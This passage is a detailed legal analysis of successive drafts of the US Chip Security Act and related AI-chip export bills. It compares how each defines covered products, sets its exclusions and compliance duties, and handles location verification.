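| Codes named | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | The same four | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and "related .z" codes |
| Catch-all | Successor or substantially similar codes | Successor or substantially similar codes | Functionally equivalent or substantially similar items |
| The bill's own datacenter test | None | Marketed for AI datacenters | Designed or marketed for datacenters (one clause has "artificial intelligence datacenter") |
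| Chip types excluded by name | None | None | Central processing units, network switch chips |
| Companies that only fabricate | No exemption | Exempt from every requirement | Exempt from the security mechanism requirement |
| What the mechanism must verify | Location | Location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year | One year |

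### The drafts of summer 2025

The July draft kept the four codes and the catch-all. It added a provision letting the Commerce Department narrow the definition to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use".

This mattered mainly for fast chips that companies sell to gamers and designers. The datacenter note in 3A090 exempts such chips only if their TPP is below 4,800. A gaming card with a TPP of 6,000 stays in 3A090.a, so the May 2025 text would have required location verification for it. Under the July draft, Commerce could have exempted it.

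The new paragraph let Commerce remove a product that nobody marketed for AI datacenters, but gave it no power to add one. Commerce did not have to use the power to remove products. For companies worried that it never would, the draft included a separate rule of construction, a clause on how to read the rest of the bill, which said that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require security mechanisms for products not marketed for AI datacenters.

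A company could easily evade a test based on marketing alone by designing a chip for server racks, calling it a workstation processor in its brochures, and selling it to distributors who know what it is for. BIS avoids this in 3A090 by asking whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for datacenters, so the design counts even if the company doesn't market the chip for that use. The 2025 drafts dropped the word "designed", but the June 2026 amendment includes it.

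Huizenga's August version was unfinished. It is labeled "Discussion Draft" and still contains the drafters' bracketed notes, including a question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep. Its definition has one useful change and one mistake.

The August version made it easier to read "substantially similar" as covering encryption codes such as 5A002.z. In the May 2025 text, limb (C) put "successor" and "substantially similar" side by side, so a server maker could argue that both referred to codes BIS might create later. The August version moved "successor" into the lines that name the four codes and left "substantially similar" on its own, which makes it harder to read that phrase as just another term for replacement codes.

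The mistake was in the cross-references. Limb (C) was supposed to compare other codes with the four that the bill names. After the drafters renumbered the definition, it compared them with "subparagraphs (A) and (B)", but subparagraph (B) was now Commerce's power to modify the definition. That power referred to a subparagraph (C) that no longer existed. A court would probably have worked out what the drafters meant, but a company could have cited the errors as a reason not to comply.

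The amendment did not become law. The bill's next step was a committee vote the following spring.

### The Supermicro indictment and the committee vote

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the indictment to the new urgency behind the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week after the indictment, on 26 March.

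The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the defendants in the dummy-server case allegedly used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. It also describes a second case, announced on 25 March, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of a server with eight GPUs than of a single chip. If the 600 items were servers, both cases involved the kind of product whose code the May 2025 text might have missed.

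Lawmakers from both parties backed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government, and the committee approved it by voice vote.

The committee text made a large change to the duty in the May 2025 text, which required location verification. As Rehman quotes the new version, a covered product that goes abroad needs a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". This leaves more ways to comply, because a company can sometimes show that a chip has not gone to China without knowing exactly where it is, for instance by having its own staff count the chips in a locked building every month.

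It also fails to cover some kinds of diversion. The June amendment, which keeps the same phrase, defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. If a distributor in Singapore sells servers to a Chinese shell company that runs them in Singapore, the servers have reached the wrong user but not a destination of concern. The May 2025 text would at least have required a licence holder to report the change of user.

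The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee text, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Because companies already need a licence to export advanced AI chips, the office treated the security mechanism as one more licence condition, which does not count as a "mandate" on private companies under US budget law. The only mandate it found was a duty on companies without licences to give Commerce information on request, and it expected the cost to stay below the legal threshold of $214 million a year.

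That reasoning is now out of date. The office published its estimate on 1 May, and in November BIS abolished the worldwide licence requirement for the fastest chips. Many exports to allied countries therefore need no licence but would still need a security mechanism. The estimate leaves out the cost of this new obligation for these exports.

### The codes in the June 2026 amendment

Huizenga offered the next version on 28 June 2026, as an amendment to the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027. It replaces the three parts of the May 2025 definition with a single sentence. A covered product is "a certain integrated circuit, computer, or other product" under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z or "related .z" codes, or one of the "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items".

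The June amendment settles most of the argument about encrypted servers, because an encryption engine could no longer take a server out of the bill. The amendment names 5A002.z, the code that BIS agents gave for several Supermicro servers. Its phrase "related .z" also covers 5A992.z, 3A001.z, 4A003.z and the other .z codes in the group. BIS uses the same phrase for the same group, so Commerce would have little trouble applying it.

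The requirements probably don't apply to software. Two of the .z codes cover software, and "other product" read alone might include a program under 5D992.z, but the bill's next paragraph limits the requirements to circuits, computers, electronic assemblies and components.

Under the June amendment's catch-all, Commerce would compare items instead of codes, as it would have under the May 2025 text by asking whether 5A992.z was similar to 4A090. This could bring in a product that carries none of the listed codes. For example, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 2,300 on an 814 mm² die has a performance density of about 2.8, so it falls just outside 3A090. It does the same work only 8% more slowly than a chip with a TPP of 2,500 on the same die, which falls under 3A090.b. Commerce would have to decide whether the slower chip is "substantially similar".

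In ordinary English, a chip that falls just short of the 3A090 thresholds is "equivalent" to one that meets them. But if similarity to a covered chip is enough, the thresholds no longer set the limit of what is covered, and a company whose product falls short of them cannot tell whether it has to comply. The better reading is probably that an item is equivalent if it meets the same performance limits but is classified under another code. The text does not say this, however, so a Commerce Secretary could use the broader reading to cover chips designed to fall just under the limits.

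High-bandwidth memory is still in the definition, because the June amendment refers to 3A090 as a whole and paragraph .c covers separate memory stacks. None of the exclusions applies to these stacks, which go into datacenter processors and are neither central processing units nor network switches. Memory stacks cannot report their location, but this is less of a problem now because the June amendment accepts an inventory as a security mechanism, and a packaging company can count the stacks in its storeroom.

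### Three versions of the datacenter test

The June amendment tests for datacenter use in three separate places, with slightly different words:

- Commerce "shall routinely modify" the definition so that it covers only products "designed or marketed for datacenter use".
- The exclusions remove chips, and products containing them, that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center".
- A rule of construction says that nothing directs Commerce to require mechanisms for products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use".

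In 2025 Commerce could have narrowed the definition but did not have to. The June amendment requires it to do so "routinely" but gives no interval. The exclusion also applies without any action by Commerce, so the maker of a gaming card would not have to wait for a new regulation.

Neither the exclusion nor Commerce's duty has a performance ceiling, unlike the datacenter note in 3A090, so a gaming chip of any speed is exempt. As gaming cards get faster, more of them will carry the code 3A090.a but still need no security mechanism. This leaves a gap in the bill for a buyer who fills a warehouse with such cards and trains models on them, because the test depends on the seller's plans rather than the buyer's.

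The phrase "not designed or marketed" also leaves some room for argument. It most naturally means "neither designed nor marketed", so a chip designed for datacenters remains covered even if its maker advertises it only for desktops. A company could argue that it means "either not designed or not marketed", which would let the company avoid coverage by changing its advertising. That argument would probably fail because it conflicts with Commerce's duty to keep covering products "designed or marketed" for datacenters.

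The words "artificial intelligence" in the rule of construction are harder to explain, because many datacenter chips do other work, such as weather simulation or video game streaming. Suppose a vendor designs an accelerator for scientific computing with a TPP of 5,000. The definition would cover it and the exclusions would not exempt it, because laboratories run it in a datacenter. But under the rule of construction, the Act would not direct Commerce to require a mechanism for it.

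One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring Commerce to act on AI datacenter chips and letting it choose whether to act on other datacenter chips. Under the rule, the Act does not "direct" Commerce to act on those other chips, but that does not forbid it from doing so. A vendor would reply that the Act gives Commerce power only by directing it to act, so Commerce has no power under the Act where there is no direction. Commerce could then rely on its general authority over exports, which the amendment expressly preserves. In practice the dispute would affect few products, because a chip fast enough to meet the 3A090 limits can usually run AI models, and vendors usually advertise that.

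### Exclusions attached to the wrong term

The main duty in the June amendment applies to a "covered integrated circuit product", but the exclusions apply to a "covered integrated circuit". The amendment doesn't define the second term or use it anywhere else.

The likely cause is copying. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted another amendment the same week, whose file name includes the surname of Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That amendment uses "covered integrated circuit" as its defined term, and its first two exclusions match Huizenga's word for word. Huizenga's version adds a third exclusion, for network switch chips.

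If a court read the words literally, the exclusions would have no effect, because no duty depends on the term they narrow. This would hardly matter for gaming chips, since Commerce would still have to restrict the definition to datacenter products. But companies sell huge numbers of central processing units and network switch chips for datacenters, so only the exclusion could exempt any that met the 3A090 limits.

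A court would probably not read the exclusions as having no effect, because judges try to avoid such readings and the drafters' aim is plain enough. But even if the exclusions apply to the right term, the copying created a second problem. In the other amendment, a "covered integrated circuit" includes a product that contains a covered chip, so a machine built around an excluded chip has nothing covered inside. Huizenga's amendment lacks that link. It excludes non-datacenter chips and "products containing" them, but its exclusions for processors and switches mention only the chips.

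A server with no GPUs could have two central processing units fast enough to meet the 3A090 limits. The processors are excluded if the vendor ships them alone, but they bring the server under 4A090, and no exclusion mentions such a server. This difference must be unintentional. Adding the word "product" in one place and "products containing" in two others would fix it.

The exclusion for processors removes microprocessors "that are not graphics processing units or similar products" from the definition. Custom AI chips are microprocessors and not GPUs, but they count as "similar products" because a chip whose main job is to multiply matrices for neural networks does the same work as a datacenter GPU. The same phrase probably keeps a package that combines a central processor and a GPU within the definition, though the amendment gives no rule for combinations. It does give one for network switches,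 excluding chips whose "dominant function" is routing traffic, so switch chips that also do arithmetic on the data passing through them can remain outside the definition.

The next table applies the two definitions to some imaginary products. It assumes that the June exclusions work as their drafters meant them to.

| Product sent abroad | May 2025 text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| AI server under 5A002.z | Probably covered, but open to dispute | Covered |
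| Gaming card, TPP 6,000 | Covered | Outside |
| Gaming card, TPP 3,000 | Outside | Outside |
| Separate stack of high-bandwidth memory under 3A090.c | Covered on a literal reading | Covered on a literal reading |
| Datacenter accelerator for scientific computing, TPP 5,000 | Covered | Covered, but Commerce may not have to act |
| Central processing unit that meets the 3A090 limits | Covered | Outside |
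| Datacenter AI chip just under the 3A090 limits | Outside | Open to dispute |

### Who would have to do the work

A product can be covered even if its maker has little to do. The duty applies to the product, and the June amendment does not specify who must install or operate the mechanism. It requires Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" the rule should bind. Three other parts of the text narrow who could be bound.

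The first is an exemption for fabricators, which dates from the July 2025 draft. A company that fabricates a covered product is exempt from the mechanism requirement unless it also designs that product. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures chips to Nvidia's designs, so the requirement would apply to Nvidia but not to TSMC. Samsung would be exempt for a processor it made for a customer, but not for its own memory stacks. US export rules also presume that some ordinary chips are 3A090.a when a foundry ships them. Under the exemption, a foundry would not have to secure such a chip just because its designer had failed to send the right paperwork.

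The exemption refers to anyone who fabricates a covered integrated circuit *product*, and servers are such products. A contract manufacturer that assembles servers to another company's design could therefore claim to be a fabricator, although in the chip industry "fabricate" usually means to make the silicon. Supermicro could not make the same claim for servers it designs itself.

Fabricators lost part of their exemption between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 drafts exempted them from "any requirements" of the Act, but the June amendment exempts them only from "chip security mechanism requirements". Under the 2025 drafts, Commerce could demand information for its record of chips and users only from people with a licence or other authorization. Under the June amendment, it can demand that information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing, distributing or exporting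 a covered product that goes abroad. TSMC would have to answer, as would the security firm at a data center in Malaysia if Commerce could enforce the demand there.

The Congressional Budget Office expected companies to have this information readily available. That is plausible for a designer's direct sales, but much less so for chips that have changed hands several times, which are the ones BIS would most want to find. Commerce doesn't have to keep the record. Rehman argues that it should, partly because a register of exported chips could later help countries verify an AI treaty.

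Under a rule in the amendment, nothing in it directs Commerce to apply any requirement to products inside the United States. A US data center therefore need not comply with the Act until it sells its old GPUs abroad. Read very strictly, the rule would also stop Commerce from requiring a mechanism before a chip is exported, while it is still in the United States. The May 2025 text required the mechanism "before" export. The June amendment drops that word from the main duty, and an audit at the buyer's site can only happen after the chip arrives anyway.

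The list of accepted mechanisms affects the burden most. In the May 2025 text, "chip security mechanism" meant any safeguard in software, firmware, hardware or physical form, with no examples. The July 2025 draft added a list, and the June amendment has much the same one:

- **Audits or inventories at the approved destination.** The work falls mainly on the company that runs the data center and on whoever inspects it.
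- **Periodic attestations that all the products are accounted for.** A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce finds reliable can sign these. For a US company and its subsidiaries, the June amendment requires secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
- **Location checks by "ping".** A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore that quickly. This needs secure software or firmware, so much of the work would fall on the chip's designer.
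- **Other methods that Commerce approves.**

One mechanism is enough, and Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a large American cloud company could install an Nvidia server in its own data center in Germany and sign an attestation twice a year, while Commerce might require location checks on an identical server bought by a Malaysian reseller. Both machines have the same code and meet the same definition, but only the second needs anything to run on the chip. Compliance would be particularly easy for an American cloud company that designs its own AI chips and never sells them, since it could attest to its own inventory.

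The dummy servers in the New York case show how audits can fail. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. Commerce could respond by requiring pings for risky buyers, which would shift work from data-center operators to chip designers without changing the definition.

### Industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

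Among the opponents, Rehman mainly blames the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chip companies, for the longer deadlines. Rehman presents this as an assumption and offers no evidence.

The changes suggest that the drafters took several objections seriously, including the risk of hacking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* linked that risk partly to a clause in the original bill that directed officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. The July 2025 draft removed that clause, along with a study of how to verify what work a chip is doing. It also added that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or anything else that would undermine the chip's cybersecurity. The June amendment weakened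 this last limit slightly, so that it covers only mechanisms that would "meaningfully" undermine cybersecurity.

Another group of changes reduced cost and delay for manufacturers. None of the later versions would direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, which could have meant redesigning products already on sale. Commerce would have a year to impose the main duty, instead of 180 days, and would gain the power to waive the requirements if they benefit foreign competitors.

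The June amendment, which came after the committee's vote, weakened the bill further. The committee text had told Commerce to require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the amendment, Commerce must require it only as far as its own report to Congress recommends, and that report has to consider cost and American technology leadership. The committee text also said that Commerce's final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail verification, which the amendment changed to "may include". If Commerce had little enthusiasm for the Act, it could therefore cover many products but require very little of the companies involved.

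Supporters reply that the requirements are modest and the smuggling is real. In a release from Huizenga's office, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, argued that the bill would make American chips harder to steal, protect jobs, and carry out the part of President Trump's AI Action Plan that calls for location verification. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, urged committee members to vote for the bill as a bipartisan national security measure and said it would require chip *manufacturers* to adopt technical safeguards. This was already a simplification, because audits and attestations can meet the duty and a data-center operator can carry out either.

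Nvidia, the industry's largest company, has weakened the industry's case that chip tracking is technically unworkable. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article of November 2026, reports that Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, the bill's lead Democrat in the House, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, so Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced a new requirement for its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI computing power. They would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. If Nvidia can require this by contract, it can hardly argue that a law requiring something similar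 is unworkable. However, the software has not yet been tested against smugglers who want to disable it, and smaller vendors may not have an equivalent.

### Into the defense bill

Huizenga filed the June text with the House Rules Committee as an amendment to H.R. 8800, the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Filing is only a request, because the committee decides which amendments the House may debate and vote on. The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

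On 17 July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to write the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures into the defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act concerns chip-making machines. China's government objected at once.

The Senate has its own defense bill, S. 4784. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with a version that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Leaders of the two chambers often settle the differences in private and publish a single compromise text. That text can use the House's wording, the Senate's, or something new, so it may not include the June wording even if House negotiators prefer it.

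The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, so its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, had a strong say over the package. On 3 December he signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures. Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a hearing where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

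Every version of the Chip Security Act starts from the codes for advanced computing products, and the versions since July 2025 are meant to cover only datacenter chips. All are narrower than the rule described by Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures and said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Faisal's summary is closer to the June text. He writes that Commerce would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. If his summary is accurate, the negotiators have kept inventories as an alternative to tracking.

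As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was not law and the compromise text had not been released, though it might be within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the defense bill and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a provision in the final text is likely to become law. If the final text keeps the June timetable and the president signs it in late December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its first report in July 2027, propose a rule in September and issue a final rule by the end of that year.

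Vendors would have to check the compromise text for a few terms. If negotiators returned to the four codes in the Senate's original bill, companies that ship encrypted servers could make their earlier argument again. If they kept the June list but fixed the exclusions, makers of central processors and switches would no longer have to worry about being covered. If they used "artificial intelligence datacenter use" throughout, vendors of other datacenter accelerators would have a reason to change how they market their products.

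## How other chip bills define the same products

The Chip Security Act appears to be the only bill of 2025 that would have required location verification, although Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, announced plans for another on 5 May 2025, three days before Cotton introduced the Senate bill. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking chips to check that they were where their export licences allowed, and for preventing chips from booting up if they weren't properly licensed.

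Foster's plan seems to have merged into the Chip Security Act. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, lists Foster among the lawmakers who introduced the House version on 15 May, and that bill's 180-day deadline matches Foster's six months. The Act does not include the boot-up rule, but Foster still proposed something similar in a talk at the end of May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), which called for time-limited licences for chips and for circuits that prove the chips' location.

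Other bills regulate the same chips in different ways. By November 2026, lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Of the other three, the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act concerns Chinese companies that rent foreign data centers. The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns the chips themselves and takes most of its definition of them from an earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act.

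### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. The standalone version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would require a licence to sell a covered chip to a company in China or another country of concern. To get one, the seller would have to certify that it offered the chip to US buyers first, for at least 15 business days, that it has no backlog of US orders, and that it isn't giving foreign buyers a better price.

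An "advanced integrated circuit" can qualify under that bill in either of two ways:

- **By code.** It is a chip, computer or other product under 3A090, 4A090 or "related" codes, or is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one.
- **By figures.** It is a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more; a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more; a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more; or enough bandwidth.

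Together, the three performance tests cover exactly the chips that meet the limits of paragraph .a or .b of 3A090. The bandwidth test goes further than BIS's entry. A chip meets it if its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, if its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) is at least 1,100, or if the two add up to at least 1,700. For example, a chip with 1,000 for memory and 800 for interconnect qualifies only on the total.

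The GAIN AI Act covers a datacenter chip with a TPP of 2,300 on an 814 mm² die, which falls just outside 3A090, if its maker pairs it with memory that delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained language model, so a chip like this can be more useful than its TPP suggests. The bill doesn't state whether interconnect bandwidth counts traffic in one direction or both, and counting both would double the figure. A link that moves 600 gigabytes per second each way meets the bill's threshold only if both directions count.

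Banks had first tried a definition without codes, in an amendment he offered to a defense bill in September. That version, in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), used only figures and took only the meanings of its terms from 3A090. It lacked the 4,800 test, so a very fast chip with a density below 1.6 could escape the performance limits. At a TPP of 4,800, such a chip would need more than 3,000 mm² of silicon, several times the size of an H100. The amendment also had no exclusion for chips outside datacenters, whereas the standalone bill excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for data centers", whatever their speed.

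The Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act 77 to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), but the final defense act left it out. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 included the GAIN AI Act's core principles.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

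Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026. Huizenga cosponsored the House bill and Cotton cosponsored the Senate version, so the lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act have backed two rather different definitions of an AI chip.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require a licence for every sale of a covered chip to a company that is in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. Commerce would have to send each application to Congress at least 30 days before approving it. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans.

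Its definition of "covered integrated circuit" gives the same two ways for a chip to qualify as the GAIN AI Act, with the same figures. It mainly adds an example of a "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" product, which is "certain similar products" under 5A002.z, one of the encryption codes.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps this definition and adds a higher tier, the "restricted integrated circuit", for which Commerce would have to refuse every licence to a country of concern. A covered chip is restricted if it meets any of these tests:

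- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more;
- a first sale date after 1 January 2026 and performance that meets any of the three ordinary performance tests. (The bill refers to when a vendor "first marketed" the chip for sale.)

The H100, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of 19.4, is covered but not restricted. FDD Action gives Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation as an example of what the higher tier would catch. Because of the date test, a new chip can be restricted even if it is much slower than the H100. For example, a datacenter chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 1,700 on a 500 mm² die would have a density of 3.4, so it would be restricted. Commerce could never license that chip for China, but it could license the H100, which is about nine times as fast. The drafters probably wanted to stop vendors from designing new chips to fit just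 under the limits, as Nvidia did after October 2022.

The table compares the three texts.

| | GAIN AI Act, standalone | AI OVERWATCH Act, House | AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes named | 3A090, 4A090, related codes | The same, with 5A002.z as an example of similar products | As in the House version |
| Method for calculating TPP | 3A090, no date given | 3A090 as of 15 December 2025 | 3A090 as of 1 January 2026 |
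| Commerce's power over the figures | May add new ones 36 months after enactment | May add or modify them 18 months after sending Congress a strategy | May add or modify them 24 months after sending a strategy, with further conditions |
| Exclusions | Not for datacenters | Not for datacenters | Not for datacenters; central processing units |
| Sale to a Chinese company | Licence, after US buyers have had first refusal | Licence, after notice to Congress | The same for most covered chips; no licence for restricted ones |

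These are the texts as introduced, and the AI OVERWATCH Act has changed since. The April text put no time limit on the ban for restricted chips. By July, a version in the Senate's defense bill had cut a two-year ban on the most advanced chips to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Sen. Jim Banks' office reposted. Negotiators may have changed the figures too.

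### Location checks and trusted companies

Neither bill makes location verification a condition of anything. The obvious place for it would have been the exemption that both bills offer to a "trusted United States person", a US company that could ship covered chips to countries outside the list of concern without certain licences, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To earn that status a company must:

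- set security standards that guard against diversion;
- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10 percent of its ownership in countries of concern;
- prefer suppliers that help revive American chip manufacturing;
- pass an annual audit or sign an attestation.

Commerce could decide that good security includes location checks, but the bills don't tell it to. (The GAIN AI Act's exemption also appears to contain a slip. It waives licences under section 742.4 of the EAR, on national security, while the licence requirement for 3A090 comes from section 742.6, on regional stability. The AI OVERWATCH Act cites 742.6.)

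Before licensing a sale to a country of concern under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce must certify to Congress that there are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer doesn't support that country's military or intelligence services. This is the closest the Act comes to a tracking requirement. A location check would be weak evidence that the buyer isn't supporting them, because a chip can stay at its approved address in Shanghai and still be used for the Chinese army's work.

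### If BIS raised the threshold

The Chip Security Act's definition changes whenever BIS edits the entries it refers to, for example if BIS took the H100 out of 3A090. Figures written into a statute, however, stay the same until Congress changes them or lets Commerce do so.

Raising the TPP threshold in 3A090.a.1 from 4,800 to 20,000 would not remove the H100 from 3A090, because its density of 19.4 exceeds the 5.92 threshold in 3A090.a.2. If BIS also raised that density threshold to 20 and left paragraph .b alone, the H100 would fall outside 3A090, because paragraph .b covers only densities below 5.92. Servers built around the H100 would also fall outside 4A090 and the .z paragraphs.

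If Commerce removed the H100 from the control list, the chip would no longer need location verification under the May 2025 text of the Chip Security Act. The June 2026 amendment would give almost the same result. Commerce could call the H100 "substantially similar" to a chip still on the list, but it would be unlikely to do so just after releasing it. The H100 would remain covered under the GAIN AI Act and both versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act, because its total processing performance (TPP) is above the 4,800 threshold written into those bills.

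BIS could also narrow the GAIN AI Act's coverage by changing how TPP is calculated instead of changing the threshold, because the bill takes its method from 3A090 without saying which date's version applies. If BIS stopped multiplying by bit length, the H100's TPP would fall from 15,832 to 1,979 and its density to about 2.4, below the thresholds in all three performance tests. The chip would then be covered only under the bandwidth test, since its memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second. The AI OVERWATCH Act avoids this by using the method in effect on a particular day.

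The Chip Security Act is better read as following changes to the ECCNs it cites. The May 2025 text also covers "successor" codes, so its drafters clearly expected the list to change. A vendor might argue that this Act also adopts the ECCNs as they stood at enactment. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court described a rule of interpretation under which a statute that refers to another by its section number adopts that law as it stood on the day of enactment, and an ECCN is a similarly specific reference. But the rule is about statutes, which change rarely, while BIS constantly edits the list of ECCNs.

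If BIS lowered a threshold, the combined definitions would expand as easily as the Chip Security Act's, because the newly controlled chips would be classified under 3A090, which the bills cover by code. BIS could therefore expand these bills' coverage but, at least for some years, could not reduce it. Including the code avoids the main danger of writing figures into law, which is that the statute misses chips BIS controls later. If Congress had copied only BIS's 2022 test into a statute, the chips with slower links that Nvidia sold to China would have stayed outside it even after BIS controlled them in 2023.

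The drawback is that the figures will become outdated. A TPP of 4,800 is already less than a third of that of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, and within a few years almost any datacenter accelerator may reach it. Under the GAIN AI Act, Commerce could only add parameters, which can't remove a chip from coverage. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce could raise the figures, but only after a waiting period that starts when it sends Congress a national strategy, and neither version of the bill sets a deadline for that. Commerce would still have a strong reason to hurry, because it would have to refuse all licences to send covered chips to countries of concern until two weeks after it delivered the strategy.

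Outdated thresholds would do less harm in the AI OVERWATCH Act than in the Chip Security Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act restricts sales to a few hostile countries, so a low threshold would mainly reduce vendors' sales there. The Chip Security Act applies to shipments everywhere, so if nobody could raise its threshold, it would eventually require security mechanisms on ordinary hardware bound for Canada or Japan.

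### Two definitions in one defense bill

If the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act both passed as now written, their definitions would not legally conflict. The AI OVERWATCH Act defines its terms only for its own section of the Export Control Reform Act, and each definition would apply to its own bill's requirements. But exporters would need two lists of products, and the lists would differ in ways that matter for smuggling.

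The bills differ most clearly on the chip with a TPP of 2,300 and fast memory. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a licence to sell it to a Chinese company. The Chip Security Act would not require it to have a security mechanism when exported to Singapore, unless Commerce interpreted "substantially similar" broadly. Smuggling the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen would violate the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the Chip Security Act would not help BIS detect it. If BIS raised the 3A090 thresholds, the same gap would open for faster chips.

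The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act excludes network switch chips by name, but the AI OVERWATCH Act might cover some of them. A switch chip that carries 51.2 terabits per second moves 6,400 gigabytes per second, almost six times the interconnect threshold in the AI OVERWATCH Act. If the chip counts as having a "digital processing unit", which the bill doesn't define, its maker would need a licence to sell it to a Chinese data center.

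Courts often read related provisions of one act together, which could settle some of the Chip Security Act's ambiguities. The AI OVERWATCH Act gives dates when it freezes a reference to 3A090, so a court would have more reason to read the Chip Security Act's undated references as including later amendments. The AI OVERWATCH Act's example of a "substantially similar" product is one classified under 5A002.z, which has the same performance but a different code. This supports reading the phrase narrowly in the Chip Security Act, so that it doesn't cover chips just under the limits. The support is modest because the AI OVERWATCH Act covers some of those chips through separate numerical limits, which the Chip Security Act lacks.

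An American cloud company would have to satisfy both laws when it sent chips to its own data centers abroad. Trusted status would exempt it from some licence requirements but not from the security mechanism. The same paperwork might satisfy both laws, because the attestation that the June amendment accepts from US companies largely overlaps with the yearly audit or attestation that the AI OVERWATCH Act requires from trusted companies.

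Negotiators could avoid most of these mismatches by using one definition in both measures. The June amendment already borrows from Banks's April bill, closely following its exclusions for non-datacenter chips and central processing units. If both measures used the AI OVERWATCH Act's definition, the Chip Security Act would gain the bandwidth test and keep covering the H100 even if BIS changed 3A090. If both used the Chip Security Act's definition, BIS could narrow both laws by editing the Commerce Control List. That would defeat much of the purpose of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is meant to give Congress more say over chip exports.

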